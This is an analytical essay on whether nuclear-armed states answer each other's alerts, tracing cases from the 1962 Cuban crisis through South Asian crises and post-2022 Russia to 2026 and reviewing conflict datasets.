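Strategic Air Command went further, to DEFCON 2, on 24 October, the day the blockade took effect. At the peak, according to Ritter, it flew 75 B-52 sorties a day. Crews carrying nuclear weapons stayed in the air for 24 hours until others replaced them, and about 133 tanker flights a day refuelled them. The command scattered 183 smaller B-47 bombers across military and civilian airfields. By 3 November its commander had ordered the number of missiles on alert raised to 186. Crews converted training missiles into working weapons, ran short of propellant and received special orders to bypass some safety rules.

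DEFCON 2 cannot have caused the Soviet alert. Soviet military intelligence in Washington seems to have detected the change on 24 October, but the news probably did not reach Moscow until the 26th. By then Soviet forces had already been on high alert for days. They could have been reacting to DEFCON 3, the speech or the blockade, but these all came at about the same time, so the effects of the three seem very hard to separate.

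After Moscow learned of DEFCON 2, American preparations led it to make its conventional air defences in Cuba readier to fire, but it still held back its offensive nuclear forces at home. On the 26th Khrushchev also heard that American military hospitals had orders to expect casualties, and the Soviet leadership became convinced that an air strike on Cuba was imminent. It gave its commander there permission to fire on American aircraft if he believed an attack was under way. The next day an air defence battery shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot.

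According to the NSA, the Soviet Union kept its offensive forces below top readiness "as if to insure that Kennedy understood" that it would not launch first. But the Soviet Union also had far fewer nuclear weapons to put on alert. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimate that at the peak of the crisis the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 500.

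Soviet weakness does not fully explain Moscow's restraint. According to Podvig, Soviet strategy in the 1960s relied on bringing the nuclear forces to high readiness during a crisis, because they were not normally ready. The Soviet Union therefore had more to lose by waiting than a state that keeps bombers in the air, so its payoff in the alert game for being caught at low readiness was very poor. Moscow still stopped short of high readiness, which suggests a deliberate choice, though it may also have judged that hurriedly arming a few hundred weapons would only invite a strike from an opponent with several thousand.

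Britain also raised its readiness. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan did not want open mobilisation, but on 27 October the Royal Air Force moved its nuclear bombers to a higher alert condition and prepared more aircraft for quick take-off. Britain was an American ally facing the same crisis, so it did not need a Soviet alert as a reason to act. Its move increased the number of weapons on alert, but it was not another step in the exchange between Washington and Moscow.

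On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, which settled the main dispute, but forces on both sides stayed at raised readiness for about three more weeks. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, put the American alert at 30 days from 22 October and the Soviet one at almost exactly the same period. Each government may have been unwilling to relax first, but they were also still arguing about the Soviet bombers in Cuba, and that dispute could equally explain why both stayed on alert.

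### October 1969: a secret alert

Soviet forces went on alert again in August 1968, when they invaded Czechoslovakia. Barrett and colleagues list no American alert at DEFCON 3 or above in response. The White House had expected the invasion because the NSA had reported the growing number of Soviet-bloc troops along the Czechoslovak border, and a rival's alert is less frightening when it has an obvious purpose elsewhere.

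A year later, in October 1969, President Richard Nixon tried to create the opposite effect by ordering an alert that he hoped the Soviet Union would notice and find hard to explain. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, reconstruct it from declassified cables. On 10 October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senior commanders to prepare a test of military readiness, without telling them why. Over nearly three weeks the air force cancelled training flights and put more bombers on ground alert, while the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. Some units stopped using their radios because an eavesdropper would notice the sudden silence.

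From 26 October, nuclear-armed bombers circled over Alaska on 18-hour flights. The Joint Chiefs ended the operation on 30 October. They had tried to keep it visible but not alarming, and had ruled out extra spy flights around the Soviet border because of the risk of an incident.

The alert was most likely meant to help end the Vietnam War on better terms. Nixon believed the Soviet Union could make North Vietnam more cooperative in peace talks, and might do so if it feared what he would do next. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary on 17 October that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had "signal-type activity going around the world" to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. In a 1972 record published by the National Security Archive (2023), Kissinger describes the general approach as raising the stakes until opponents thought Nixon might be irrational enough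 to escalate much further.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the editors of the State Department's official documentary history found no definitive explanation for the alert in the classified record. A rival suggestion is that Nixon wanted to discourage the Soviet Union from attacking China.

China was on alert in the same month. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March, and Soviet negotiators were due in Beijing on 20 October. Chinese leaders feared that the talks might be cover for a surprise attack. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, ordered the armed forces to disperse and prepare for war. The border conflict is enough to explain this order, and it gave Soviet forces in the Far East a reason to raise their readiness that had nothing to do with Vietnam. If Nixon's motive was Vietnam,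 the American and Chinese alerts overlapped by coincidence. If he was also worried about China, the danger of a Sino-Soviet war was a common cause. Neither explanation has one alert causing the other.

By 22 October the Soviet navy had reacted to American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing that exercise, presumably to hold Soviet attention. But Moscow did not help with Vietnam, and there is no sign that it raised its nuclear readiness in return. Burr and Kimball suggest in their 2022 article that Soviet leaders may have found the American moves pointless or not credible because there was no crisis between the two countries. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds", because it was both dangerous and ineffective. It also shows that spirals have a limit, since an alert that nobody can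 connect to a dispute may not frighten the rival into responding.

### October 1973: one side on DEFCON 3

The 1973 alert arose from an obvious dispute. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and by the third week of the war Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that if the Americans would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire, the Soviet Union might send troops alone. Kissinger, who was by then also secretary of state, called senior officials together that night. Early on 25 October, according to the National Security Archive, he and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered DEFCON 3 to deter a Soviet intervention. Nixon, who was drunk, took no part in the decision.

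The officials were reacting to a letter that threatened to send conventional forces. According to some later accounts, American intelligence had also reported that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. If that report influenced the decision, the United States was partly answering a Soviet nuclear move, but the details remain secret.

Readiness changed more for American bombers than for intercontinental missiles. A declassified US history records that 99.5% of the missiles were on high alert during the crisis, but they were on standing alert in peacetime anyway.

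The Soviet Union did not respond with a nuclear alert. Burr and Kimball write that Soviet leaders were disconcerted but did nothing, and that Brezhnev's threat to send troops had been a bluff. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises evidence that Soviet behaviour resulted from poor crisis management. Americans had long seen that behaviour as part of a plan to undermine their influence in the region.

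The Soviet Union did not match an open, worldwide American alert during a confrontation over a real war, which counts against a strong version of the spiral model. Supporters of the deterrence model can argue that the firm alert made the Soviet Union back down. But if Brezhnev never meant to send troops, there was nothing to deter, and Soviet inaction is equally consistent with leaders who thought the Americans had overreacted.

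By then the Soviet Union also had less need to raise its alert level. Podvig explains that from the late 1960s it had been installing missiles in silos with their warheads already fitted, and it was confident that enough of them would survive an American attack to retaliate. It could therefore deter a strike while leaving its nuclear forces as they were. This fits the alert game's prediction that a state with secure forces can more safely stay at low readiness.

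Israel may have raised its nuclear readiness earlier in the war. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, classes this as an alleged alert. Journalists later reported that Israel had prepared nuclear weapons for its missiles and aircraft in the first days, when its conventional defences seemed close to failing. But an Israeli official who was near the discussions recalled only that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, turned him down. The Israeli government has never confirmed having nuclear weapons or alerting them.

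It seems plausible that Israel took some precautionary step with its missiles, but a full alert remains unproven. Either would have been a response to the conventional attack by Egypt and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons. Either would also have come more than two weeks before the American alert, and Brezhnev's letter is enough to explain that alert.

### Alerts between the crises

In August 1976 the United States raised its readiness without a rival nuclear alert to prompt it. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, the United States put its forces in South Korea on DEFCON 3 and sent B-52 bombers as a show of force. North Korea had no nuclear weapons then, so it had no nuclear forces to put on alert. An infantryman who had taken part later indicated to Smithsonian Magazine that the crisis had come very close to an exchange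 of bombs and missiles.

In November 1979 somebody at NORAD mistakenly used a nuclear exercise tape on a live computer, producing a false warning of attack, and American forces began to take alert measures. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brezhnev learned of this from reports afterwards and wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". By then it was too late to raise Soviet readiness in response. If Soviet intelligence had detected the American measures at the time, it would have seen real preparations with no event to explain them.

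### November 1983: the disputed war scare

By the autumn of 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in years. Soviet leaders had told their intelligence services to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, in a programme known as RYaN. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Barrett and colleagues count the weeks around it among the periods of heightened Soviet alert. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm.

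If his superiors had believed the signal, they might have responded by raising readiness rather than launching. In Podvig's account, Soviet leaders could send a "preliminary command" that switched on the links needed for a launch order. They would then normally have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Because this command did not launch anything, leaders could have given it on uncertain evidence.

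Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Each year, headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war, without troops in the field. In the script, NATO was losing a war in Europe and asked for permission to use nuclear weapons. It used them, failed to stop the enemy and used more. Jones (2013) argues in *The 1983 War Scare* that the 1983 exercise was less routine than NATO has maintained. It followed a large exercise in which 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Staff also tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved to an alternate war headquarters. Some of these steps were on the list of warning signs that Soviet intelligence had orders to look for.

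The best evidence of a Soviet reaction is an American intelligence estimate from May 1984, according to which Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on high alert during the exercise and readied nuclear strike forces. But when NATO's historian interviewed several senior participants in 2006, none remembered a war scare or any unusual Soviet behaviour. Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, who played NATO's supreme commander in the exercise, was categorical that there had been none.

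These recollections are weaker evidence than they look. As Jones points out, the United States removed references to the Soviet reaction from the intelligence reports it shared with its allies, so NATO officers might not have heard about it. Soviet testimony is mixed. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the Soviet general staff the following year, did not remember Able Archer, but he recalled thinking that the wider autumn exercises in Europe were the most dangerous that NATO held.

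The historian Simon Miles goes further and argues that the war scare is a myth. He uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that its intelligence services followed Able Archer closely, understood that it was an exercise and did not expect an attack. He also argues that the RYaN programme was still being developed and could not have panicked the leadership.

The American estimate and Miles's argument can both be largely right. An exercise is a good way to hide preparations for a real attack, so a cautious military might put some aircraft on alert whenever its rival holds one. The Soviet Union could have done this without anyone in the Kremlin believing that war was imminent. The evidence that some Soviet air units raised their readiness seems fairly good, and it is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders feared an immediate attack. No similar evidence has come to light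 that the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its intercontinental missiles.

The reported Soviet measures could still have drawn a real American response. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the unusual activity during the exercise. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their readiness. Perroots advised against it because he did not think the evidence justified a real alert, and the air force did not raise its readiness in response.

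A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 thought it fortunate that the officers had not responded with an alert of their own, but noted that they had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. If they had answered the unexplained alert with another, as was usual, a simulated alert would have led to a partial Soviet one and then to a real American one. Miles's argument suggests that this sequence was less likely to end in war, but it does not rule out the first two steps.

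### How often did alerts match?

The table covers the main cases in which at least one nuclear-armed state raised its readiness. It leaves out false alarms and the 1976 crisis in Korea.

| Date | Who raised readiness first | What the rival's nuclear forces did | Was it matching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | United States, DEFCON 3 | No known Soviet alert | No |
| 11–21 September 1962 | Soviet Union, mainly defensive units | No American alert at DEFCON 3 or above | No |
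| 15 October–November 1962 | Soviet Union, preliminary; then United States, DEFCON 3 and 2 | Soviet alert rose after 22 October; offensive forces stopped short of the top | Partly; the speech and blockade were also causes |
| August 1968 | Soviet Union, during its invasion of Czechoslovakia | No American alert at DEFCON 3 or above | No |
| October 1969 | United States, secretly; China within days | No known Soviet reply to the American alert | No; China feared a Soviet attack |
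| October 1973 | Possibly Israel; later United States, DEFCON 3 | No Soviet nuclear alert | No |
| November 1983 | Soviet air units, during a NATO exercise | US Air Force chose not to respond | One-sided, and disputed |

Simultaneous alerts were rare during the Cold War. Both superpowers clearly held their forces at high readiness together only in October and November 1962, and even then Soviet offensive forces did not reach the American level. There is no confirmed case from the period in which each side brought its long-range nuclear forces close to maximum readiness because the other had.

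Seven cases are too few to show that matching is unlikely in general. For part of the period the Soviet Union lacked the means to match an American alert, and by the time it had them, many of its missiles were ready every day. In 1983 the decision depended partly on the judgement of one intelligence officer. The superpowers matched each other more fully when lowering their alerts, in the reciprocal stand-down of 1991.

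## Have nuclear powers raised their alerts together since 1991?

The United States raised its first major alert after the Cold War on 11 September 2001, when it went to DEFCON 3 in response to the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington rather than to a nuclear rival. Burr and Kimball count it as the first major change of DEFCON since 1973. Russia could see both the worldwide alert and the reason for it. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, later recalled telling President Vladimir Putin that American forces were going on alert. He replied that he knew, and that Russia had called off its own exercises.

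The other cases are harder to judge because the states involved were threatening or fighting each other. The test for matching is the same as for the Cold War cases.

### Weapons that take days to prepare

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have had a series of armed crises since. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, describe their forces as "recessed", meaning that each state needs to take several steps before it can credibly threaten to fire. Staff may have to assemble the weapon, escort it from its store to a missile unit or air base, fit it and then move the launcher into the field. An American missile in its silo needs only minutes, but Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's leader in the crisis of 2001–02, later said that Pakistan's missiles would have taken one to two days to make ready, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

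These movements also give a rival more to detect. Satellites can photograph convoys and extra guards, and eavesdroppers can intercept the orders. A missile crew whose weapon is already armed can become more alert without doing anything visible to a satellite. A government that expects to see its rival's preparations can therefore wait longer before starting its own, if it trusts its intelligence.

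A rival may not fully trust what it sees, since a convoy leaving a storage site could be delivering warheads to launchers or hiding them from an air strike. A state that waits to find out could also fall a day behind in its own preparations. Forces that take longer to ready give diplomats more time, but they also give each side a reason to begin early if it thinks war is likely.

### Kargil, 1999

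In May 1999 Pakistani soldiers and Islamic militants crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied high ground near the town of Kargil. India attacked uphill and used its air force, and Pakistan put its own air force on "red alert". *The nuclear confrontation in South Asia* (Ramana and Mian, 2003) cites estimates that between 1,200 and 2,000 people were killed or wounded.

The claim that Pakistan also prepared its nuclear weapons comes from American officials. According to South Africa's Mail & Guardian, Bruce Riedel, who worked at the White House, recalled that on 3 July there was "disturbing evidence" that Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for possible deployment. In 2015 he went further, saying that the CIA's secret daily brief for 4 July had reported the preparations and that the intelligence was "very compelling", according to NDTV. Another American who took part in the White House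 meetings was more cautious, writing in an account printed by the Khaleej Times that Pakistan "might be preparing" its forces.

These accounts probably rest on the same intelligence, so they do not confirm one another. President Bill Clinton put the claim to Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who reportedly seemed "taken aback". Sharif's army may have acted without telling him, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

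The journalist Raj Chengappa similarly reported that India had gone to "Readiness State 3", in which some bombs would be ready for fitting to missiles or aircraft at short notice. Ramana and Mian consider this the most credible of several such reports. If both reports are true, Kargil is the closest thing to a mutual nuclear alert since the Cold War. But these accounts don't establish who moved first or whether either side detected the other's preparations, and the fighting alone gave both governments enough reason to take precautions.

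### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed Pakistan and sent its army to the border, and Pakistan mobilised at once. Yusuf and Zeb put the Indian force at nearly 800,000 troops, while Ramana and Mian count just over half a million on both sides together. On either figure, the two countries matched each other on a huge scale, but with conventional forces. Pakistan finished mobilising first because its peacetime bases are close to the border.

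The nuclear signals were mixed. On 1 January 2002 India and Pakistan exchanged the locations of their nuclear facilities, as they do every year under a standing agreement. Later that month General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India seized much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or broke it up politically. Yusuf and Zeb think Pakistan meant to reassure foreign governments that it would not use nuclear weapons early in a war, though the statement can also be read as a threat.

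Tension rose again in May, after gunmen killed 31 people in an attack on a bus and an army camp in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. There were also unconfirmed reports of missile movements and unusual activity at nuclear sites. Musharraf told CNN at the time that it was "absolutely baseless" to say Pakistan had moved any nuclear weapons, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

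Musharraf's later statements were more dramatic. That December he told air force veterans that he had warned India not to expect a conventional war if its troops crossed the border. Within days he said that he had been misquoted, according to Himal Southasian's *The N-word*. In 2017 he told a Japanese newspaper that he had considered using nuclear weapons in 2002 but decided against it for fear of retaliation. These statements describe what he said and thought, and a leader can worry about nuclear war without anyone taking weapons out of storage. In the 2017 interview he also said that neither country had warheads on its missiles.

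### Mumbai to Balakot, 2008–2019

The next major crisis shows why slow forces can be useful. In November 2008 gunmen killed more than 170 people in Mumbai. During the assault, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened an imminent attack. The Pakistani military took extra precautions, and hours passed before Rice, by then secretary of state, confirmed that the call was a hoax. If missiles had been ready to fire, Pakistan's leaders might have felt they had only minutes to find out.

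In 2016 India announced that its special forces had raided targets on the Pakistani side of Kashmir. Pakistan avoided a spiral by denying that the raids had happened, which left it with nothing to retaliate for. Yusuf and Zeb suspect that this restraint encouraged India to go further next time, as the deterrence model would predict.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir. India bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, and Pakistan sent its own aircraft across the Line of Control in Kashmir the next day. Pakistan also convened its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and the military's spokesman said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means."

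India then threatened to fire missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Indian media reported that India had deployed them against six targets, and India's envoy to Pakistan later spoke of nine missiles. The Indian government denied deploying them at the time. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistani leaders did not think India was fitting nuclear warheads and prepared a conventional response.

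Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, gave a different account in a 2023 memoir. He wrote that his Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike and that India was considering its own escalation. American diplomats then spent several hours persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. If Pompeo is right, India came close to matching a Pakistani alert that may not have existed.

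Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons in this crisis or in the four others they studied, which run from 2001 to 2025. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he had unusual access but also an interest in presenting his country as careful. The lack of public evidence still matters, because preparing recessed forces should leave more traces than preparing most others.

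### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) shows how a reply can look like a new attack. India said its drone strikes on 8 May answered Pakistani drones sent the night before "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so India seemed to many Pakistanis to be escalating without cause.

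On 9 May, Vice President J. D. Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after the US government received what officials called "alarming intelligence". The day before, Vance had called the war "none of our business". Officials have not said what the intelligence was. The Stimson Center suggests that the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range missiles. It also speculates that the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear stockpile may have changed.

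The clearest nuclear signal came the next morning, when the Pakistani military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. About three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that no meeting had taken place and none was planned. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that he called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility". Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister called the meeting and then cancelled it. Either way, the announcement would have reached Washington as well as Delhi, and Pakistan could make it without moving any warheads.

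Accounts also differ on whether India attacked Pakistan's nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India struck infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence for the main rumour, that India had struck a suspected storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian air force denied it. India did hit an air base near Islamabad, just over a kilometre from the offices of Pakistan's nuclear planners. Pakistan could have taken this strike as a warning or a near miss. Either would have given it a reason to disperse its warheads, but no public evidence shows that it did.

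### Russia's "special" duty and the French submarines

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later Putin ordered the country's nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". He blamed economic sanctions and what he called aggressive statements by leading NATO members. The War Zone's *France Has Increased Its Ballistic Missile Submarine Patrols* describes the order as apparently planned, probably months before, which would make NATO's statements a pretext.

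The phrase did not correspond to any alert level that outsiders recognised. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported the next day that the command posts of the missile forces, the two main submarine fleets and the long-range bombers had begun working with extra staff. Extra staff might help Russia pass on an order more reliably, but they do not arm bombers or send submarines to sea. American defence officials said they had seen no notable movement of Russian nuclear forces.

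The United States did not raise its own alert level in response. The White House said it saw no reason to change American alert levels, and the Pentagon postponed a routine test of a long-range missile so that Russia could not misread it. The Pentagon later cancelled the test. American submarines were already at sea, so the United States risked little by leaving its alert level unchanged.

France may have reacted more strongly. It normally keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol. In March 2022 the Breton newspaper *Le Télégramme* reported three at sea, although the third may have been late returning. The navy would not confirm or deny the report. SLDinfo's *France and the Ukraine 2022 Crisis* (2022), citing *Le Monde*, reports that two boats were at sea for the first time since 1981, but The War Zone writes that France kept two on patrol until 1997.

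If the reports are accurate, this is the best candidate for nuclear matching since the Cold War. The extra patrol came after the invasion began, and President Emmanuel Macron reportedly approved it on the advice of his chief of defence staff. But the invasion and Putin's threats could have led to the same decision without the "special" duty order. A second submarine mostly makes the French force harder to destroy, so it should have alarmed Russia less than bombers on runways would.

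In October 2022 Macron said publicly that a nuclear attack in Ukraine or the surrounding region would not put France's vital interests at stake, according to the 2023 yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI. France thus seems to have made its forces more secure while suggesting that it would be slower to use them.

### Submarines, tests and the end of New START

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". He was responding to Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, who had alluded to the Dead Hand, a Soviet-era system for retaliating even if the country's leaders are dead. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

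Three days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said American submarines were already on combat duty and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. The same day, Russia dropped its voluntary limit on deploying medium-range missiles on land, but it blamed American missile deployments and had been preparing the change for months. The United States may have moved two submarines, though outsiders cannot check this, and Russia announced no nuclear alert in response.

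The exchange over nuclear testing that autumn looked more like matching, at least in the two sides' statements. In late October Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Trump then said he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 5 November Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. Russia had tested delivery systems without setting off a nuclear explosion, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would not involve one either. Both leaders cited the other side, but testing a weapon is a separate decision from putting it on alert, and these orders did not change everyday readiness.

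New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and it provided for inspections and data exchanges until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement. After the treaty expired, the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control. Kimball judged that by September 2026 it had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China.

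The treaty never limited how quickly either side could fire, so its expiry did not in itself raise anyone's alert level. Stewart and Hallowell (2026), in *Putin boosts his stock of nuclear warheads to nine-year high*, report that Russia had added 78 deployed warheads in a year, while the United States had added none. The new Russian total is the same as Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026, so the increase came before the treaty ended. The increase also does not show that more warheads were on alert. The expiry is more likely to affect readiness indirectly, because either side can now load more warheads onto its missiles and the other has less official information to judge why.

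### More rivals and a wider audience

The table leaves out New START, the 2016 raids and the crises in which neither side reported a nuclear alert.

| Date | Reported change in nuclear readiness | How firm is it? | Rival's nuclear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistan prepared weapons; India made some easier to arm | Later claims only | Order of events unknown |
| 2002 | Pakistan moved missiles | Unconfirmed; Musharraf denied it | None known |
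| 2019 | Pakistan prepared weapons, according to India | Pompeo's recollection; no public evidence | India reportedly considered escalating |
| 2022 | Russia added command staff | Official Russian statement | None by the United States; France reportedly sent out more submarines |
| May 2025 | Possible change in Pakistan's stockpile | Speculation | None known |
| August 2025 | United States moved two submarines | Trump's statement only | None known |

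Narang and Sagan count "effectively three" nuclear states in the Cold War because they group Britain and France with the United States. Three states make three pairs, while today's nine make 36. Most of those pairs are not rivals, but several rival pairs, such as India and Pakistan, include a state whose small arsenal might not survive a first strike. The alert game therefore predicts more matching among the newer nuclear powers than between the United States and Russia, but the public record does not yet show this.

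Part of the reason may be the time it takes to assemble weapons, and part may be the role of the United States. Yusuf and Zeb argue that Pakistan aimed many of its nuclear signals at Washington, hoping that worried American officials would restrain India. A rival that understands this has less reason to respond with an alert of its own. The method depends on a mediator whom both sides trust, which the two superpowers lacked during the Cold War. Yusuf and Zeb expect more direct nuclear threats if the United States stops mediating.

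Leaders also signal more openly than they once did. Nixon hid his 1969 alert from Americans and relied on Soviet intelligence to notice it. Putin gave his 2022 order on television, and Trump has made nuclear threats in public since his "fire and fury" warning to North Korea in 2017. Public threats are easy to make, but they can make it harder for a leader to back down.

Routine exercises also make it harder to identify joint alerts. National Security News' *NATO presses ahead with nuclear exercise despite Russia's warning* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NATO was preparing for its annual nuclear exercise, despite a recent warning from Russia that it could use nuclear weapons to defend its territory. RIA Novosti's *Стратегическое командование США приступило к учениям по ядерной готовности* (2026) reports that the US command in charge of nuclear forces began its annual readiness exercise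 later that month. Both were scheduled exercises rather than alerts, though the Soviet reaction to Able Archer suggests that a nervous rival may still take precautions.

Some matching alerts may also remain secret. Outsiders learned of the Soviet alert of September 1962 only decades later, and most files on the crises since 1991 are still closed. An Israeli alert would be especially hard to confirm.

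South Asia may also lose some of the delay that has helped it so far. Yusuf and Zeb expect that India could eventually keep nuclear weapons deployed on land, at sea and in the air, and that conventional strikes on nuclear forces could become part of a future war. If a submarine sails with its warheads already fitted, there is no convoy for a rival to spot, and mediators lose the two-day wait in which they could telephone both capitals.

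## What do the data say about states matching each other's military moves?

Seven Cold War cases are too few to show how often one alert leads to another. To get a larger sample, political scientists have compiled databases of hundreds of disputes, with an entry for each threat, mobilisation or attack. These databases offer fair evidence that states tend to respond to hostility with hostility, but they hardly cover nuclear alerts.

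### Counting nuclear alerts

The most widely used collection is Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID), from the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to record wars and lesser clashes since 1816. MID has a code for a nuclear alert, but its Cold War files record only each state's most serious action in a dispute. A blockade counts as a use of force and so ranks above a nuclear alert, which counts as a display of force. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Introducing ICBe* that the Cuban missile crisis appears in MID as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. MID lists individual incidents only from 1993, according to Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*.

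A newer collection, Militarized Interstate Events, lists every action. The counts in Gibler and Miller's *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Data Set* (2023) add up to 28,011 events between 1816 and 2014, of which 504 are alerts. None is a nuclear alert, although Gibler and Miller's *Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook* (2023) has a code for one. The United States did go on alert in 1960, 1962 and 1973, so the zero must come from how the coders treated those alerts. The coders may have recorded them as ordinary alerts, or left them out because they had no clear target. The superpowers also make up little of the collection. Britain and Germany account for 4,468 events and India and Pakistan for 594, while the United States and the Soviet Union are not among the top ten pairs, so they account for at most 371.

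Russell Leng's Behavioral Correlates of War follows crises move by move, which suits the question better. But the code lists in *Event Data Coding Systems* (2000) show only a general alert code for it. Integrated Data for Events Analysis, a later scheme in the same lists, puts nuclear alerts and nuclear tests in a single category.

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project describes crises since 1918 in short narratives, and Douglass, Scherer and their team broke 471 of these into separate events. "Raise in alert" is one of the actions they code, again with no separate entry for nuclear forces. In the published version of *Introducing ICBe* (2024), they caution that an "alert" in their data differs from an "alert" in MID, so researchers cannot simply combine the two counts. The narratives also leave a lot out. The team listed 51 details that recur across some 2,000 documents about the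 Cuban crisis, and the ICB narrative contains 17 of them.

*Force Without War* (1978), by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan, comes closest to a list of nuclear signals. It covers 215 occasions between 1946 and 1975 on which the United States used its armed forces for political effect. Nuclear forces played some part in 19 of them, which included alerts and movements of bombers to overseas bases. Because the book is about American actions, it cannot show how many of the 19 had a Soviet counterpart.

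| Dataset | Period | Nuclear alerts | Two-sided nuclear alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarized Interstate Disputes | 1816–2014 | Code exists, but more serious actions hide it | No reliable count possible |
| Militarized Interstate Events | 1816–2014 | None, among 504 alerts | None |
| Behavioral Correlates of War | 1816–1980 | No separate code | No count possible from the codes |
| International Crisis Behavior events | 1918–2017 | No separate code | No count possible from the codes |
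| *Force Without War* | 1946–1975 | 19 uses of nuclear forces, not all of them alerts | Covers American actions only |

The data can be wrong even on the simpler question of whether a target replied. The usual measure counts a dispute as reciprocated if the target took any military action, whether or not it resembled the first one. When coders cannot tell who fired first, Gibler and Miller list the country with the lower code number as the initiator. Under that rule, the La Plata War of 1851–52 between Brazil and Argentina, which included six battles, is coded as unreciprocated. The underlying records also change. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* is a re-evaluation of the MID data, and its current version includes lists of changes to disputes, participants and incidents.

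Software that extracts events from news reports finds far more of them, but many are false. Douglass and colleagues note that one such system, ICEWS, recorded 263 nuclear detonations between 1995 and 2019. In those years, states carried out only about twenty nuclear tests, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in war.

### Do states answer threats with threats?

The best-known evidence that states match each other's military moves is Leng's study of crises between 1816 and 1980. He coded each side's actions in sequence, picked out the attempts to influence the other side, and compared each attempt with the reply. In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies*, Leng (1993) reports "a marked degree of reciprocity" in replies to both coercive and accommodating moves. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in a review of the field titled *Reciprocity in International Studies*, add that he found reciprocity was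 stronger for coercion, but they don't report how much stronger.

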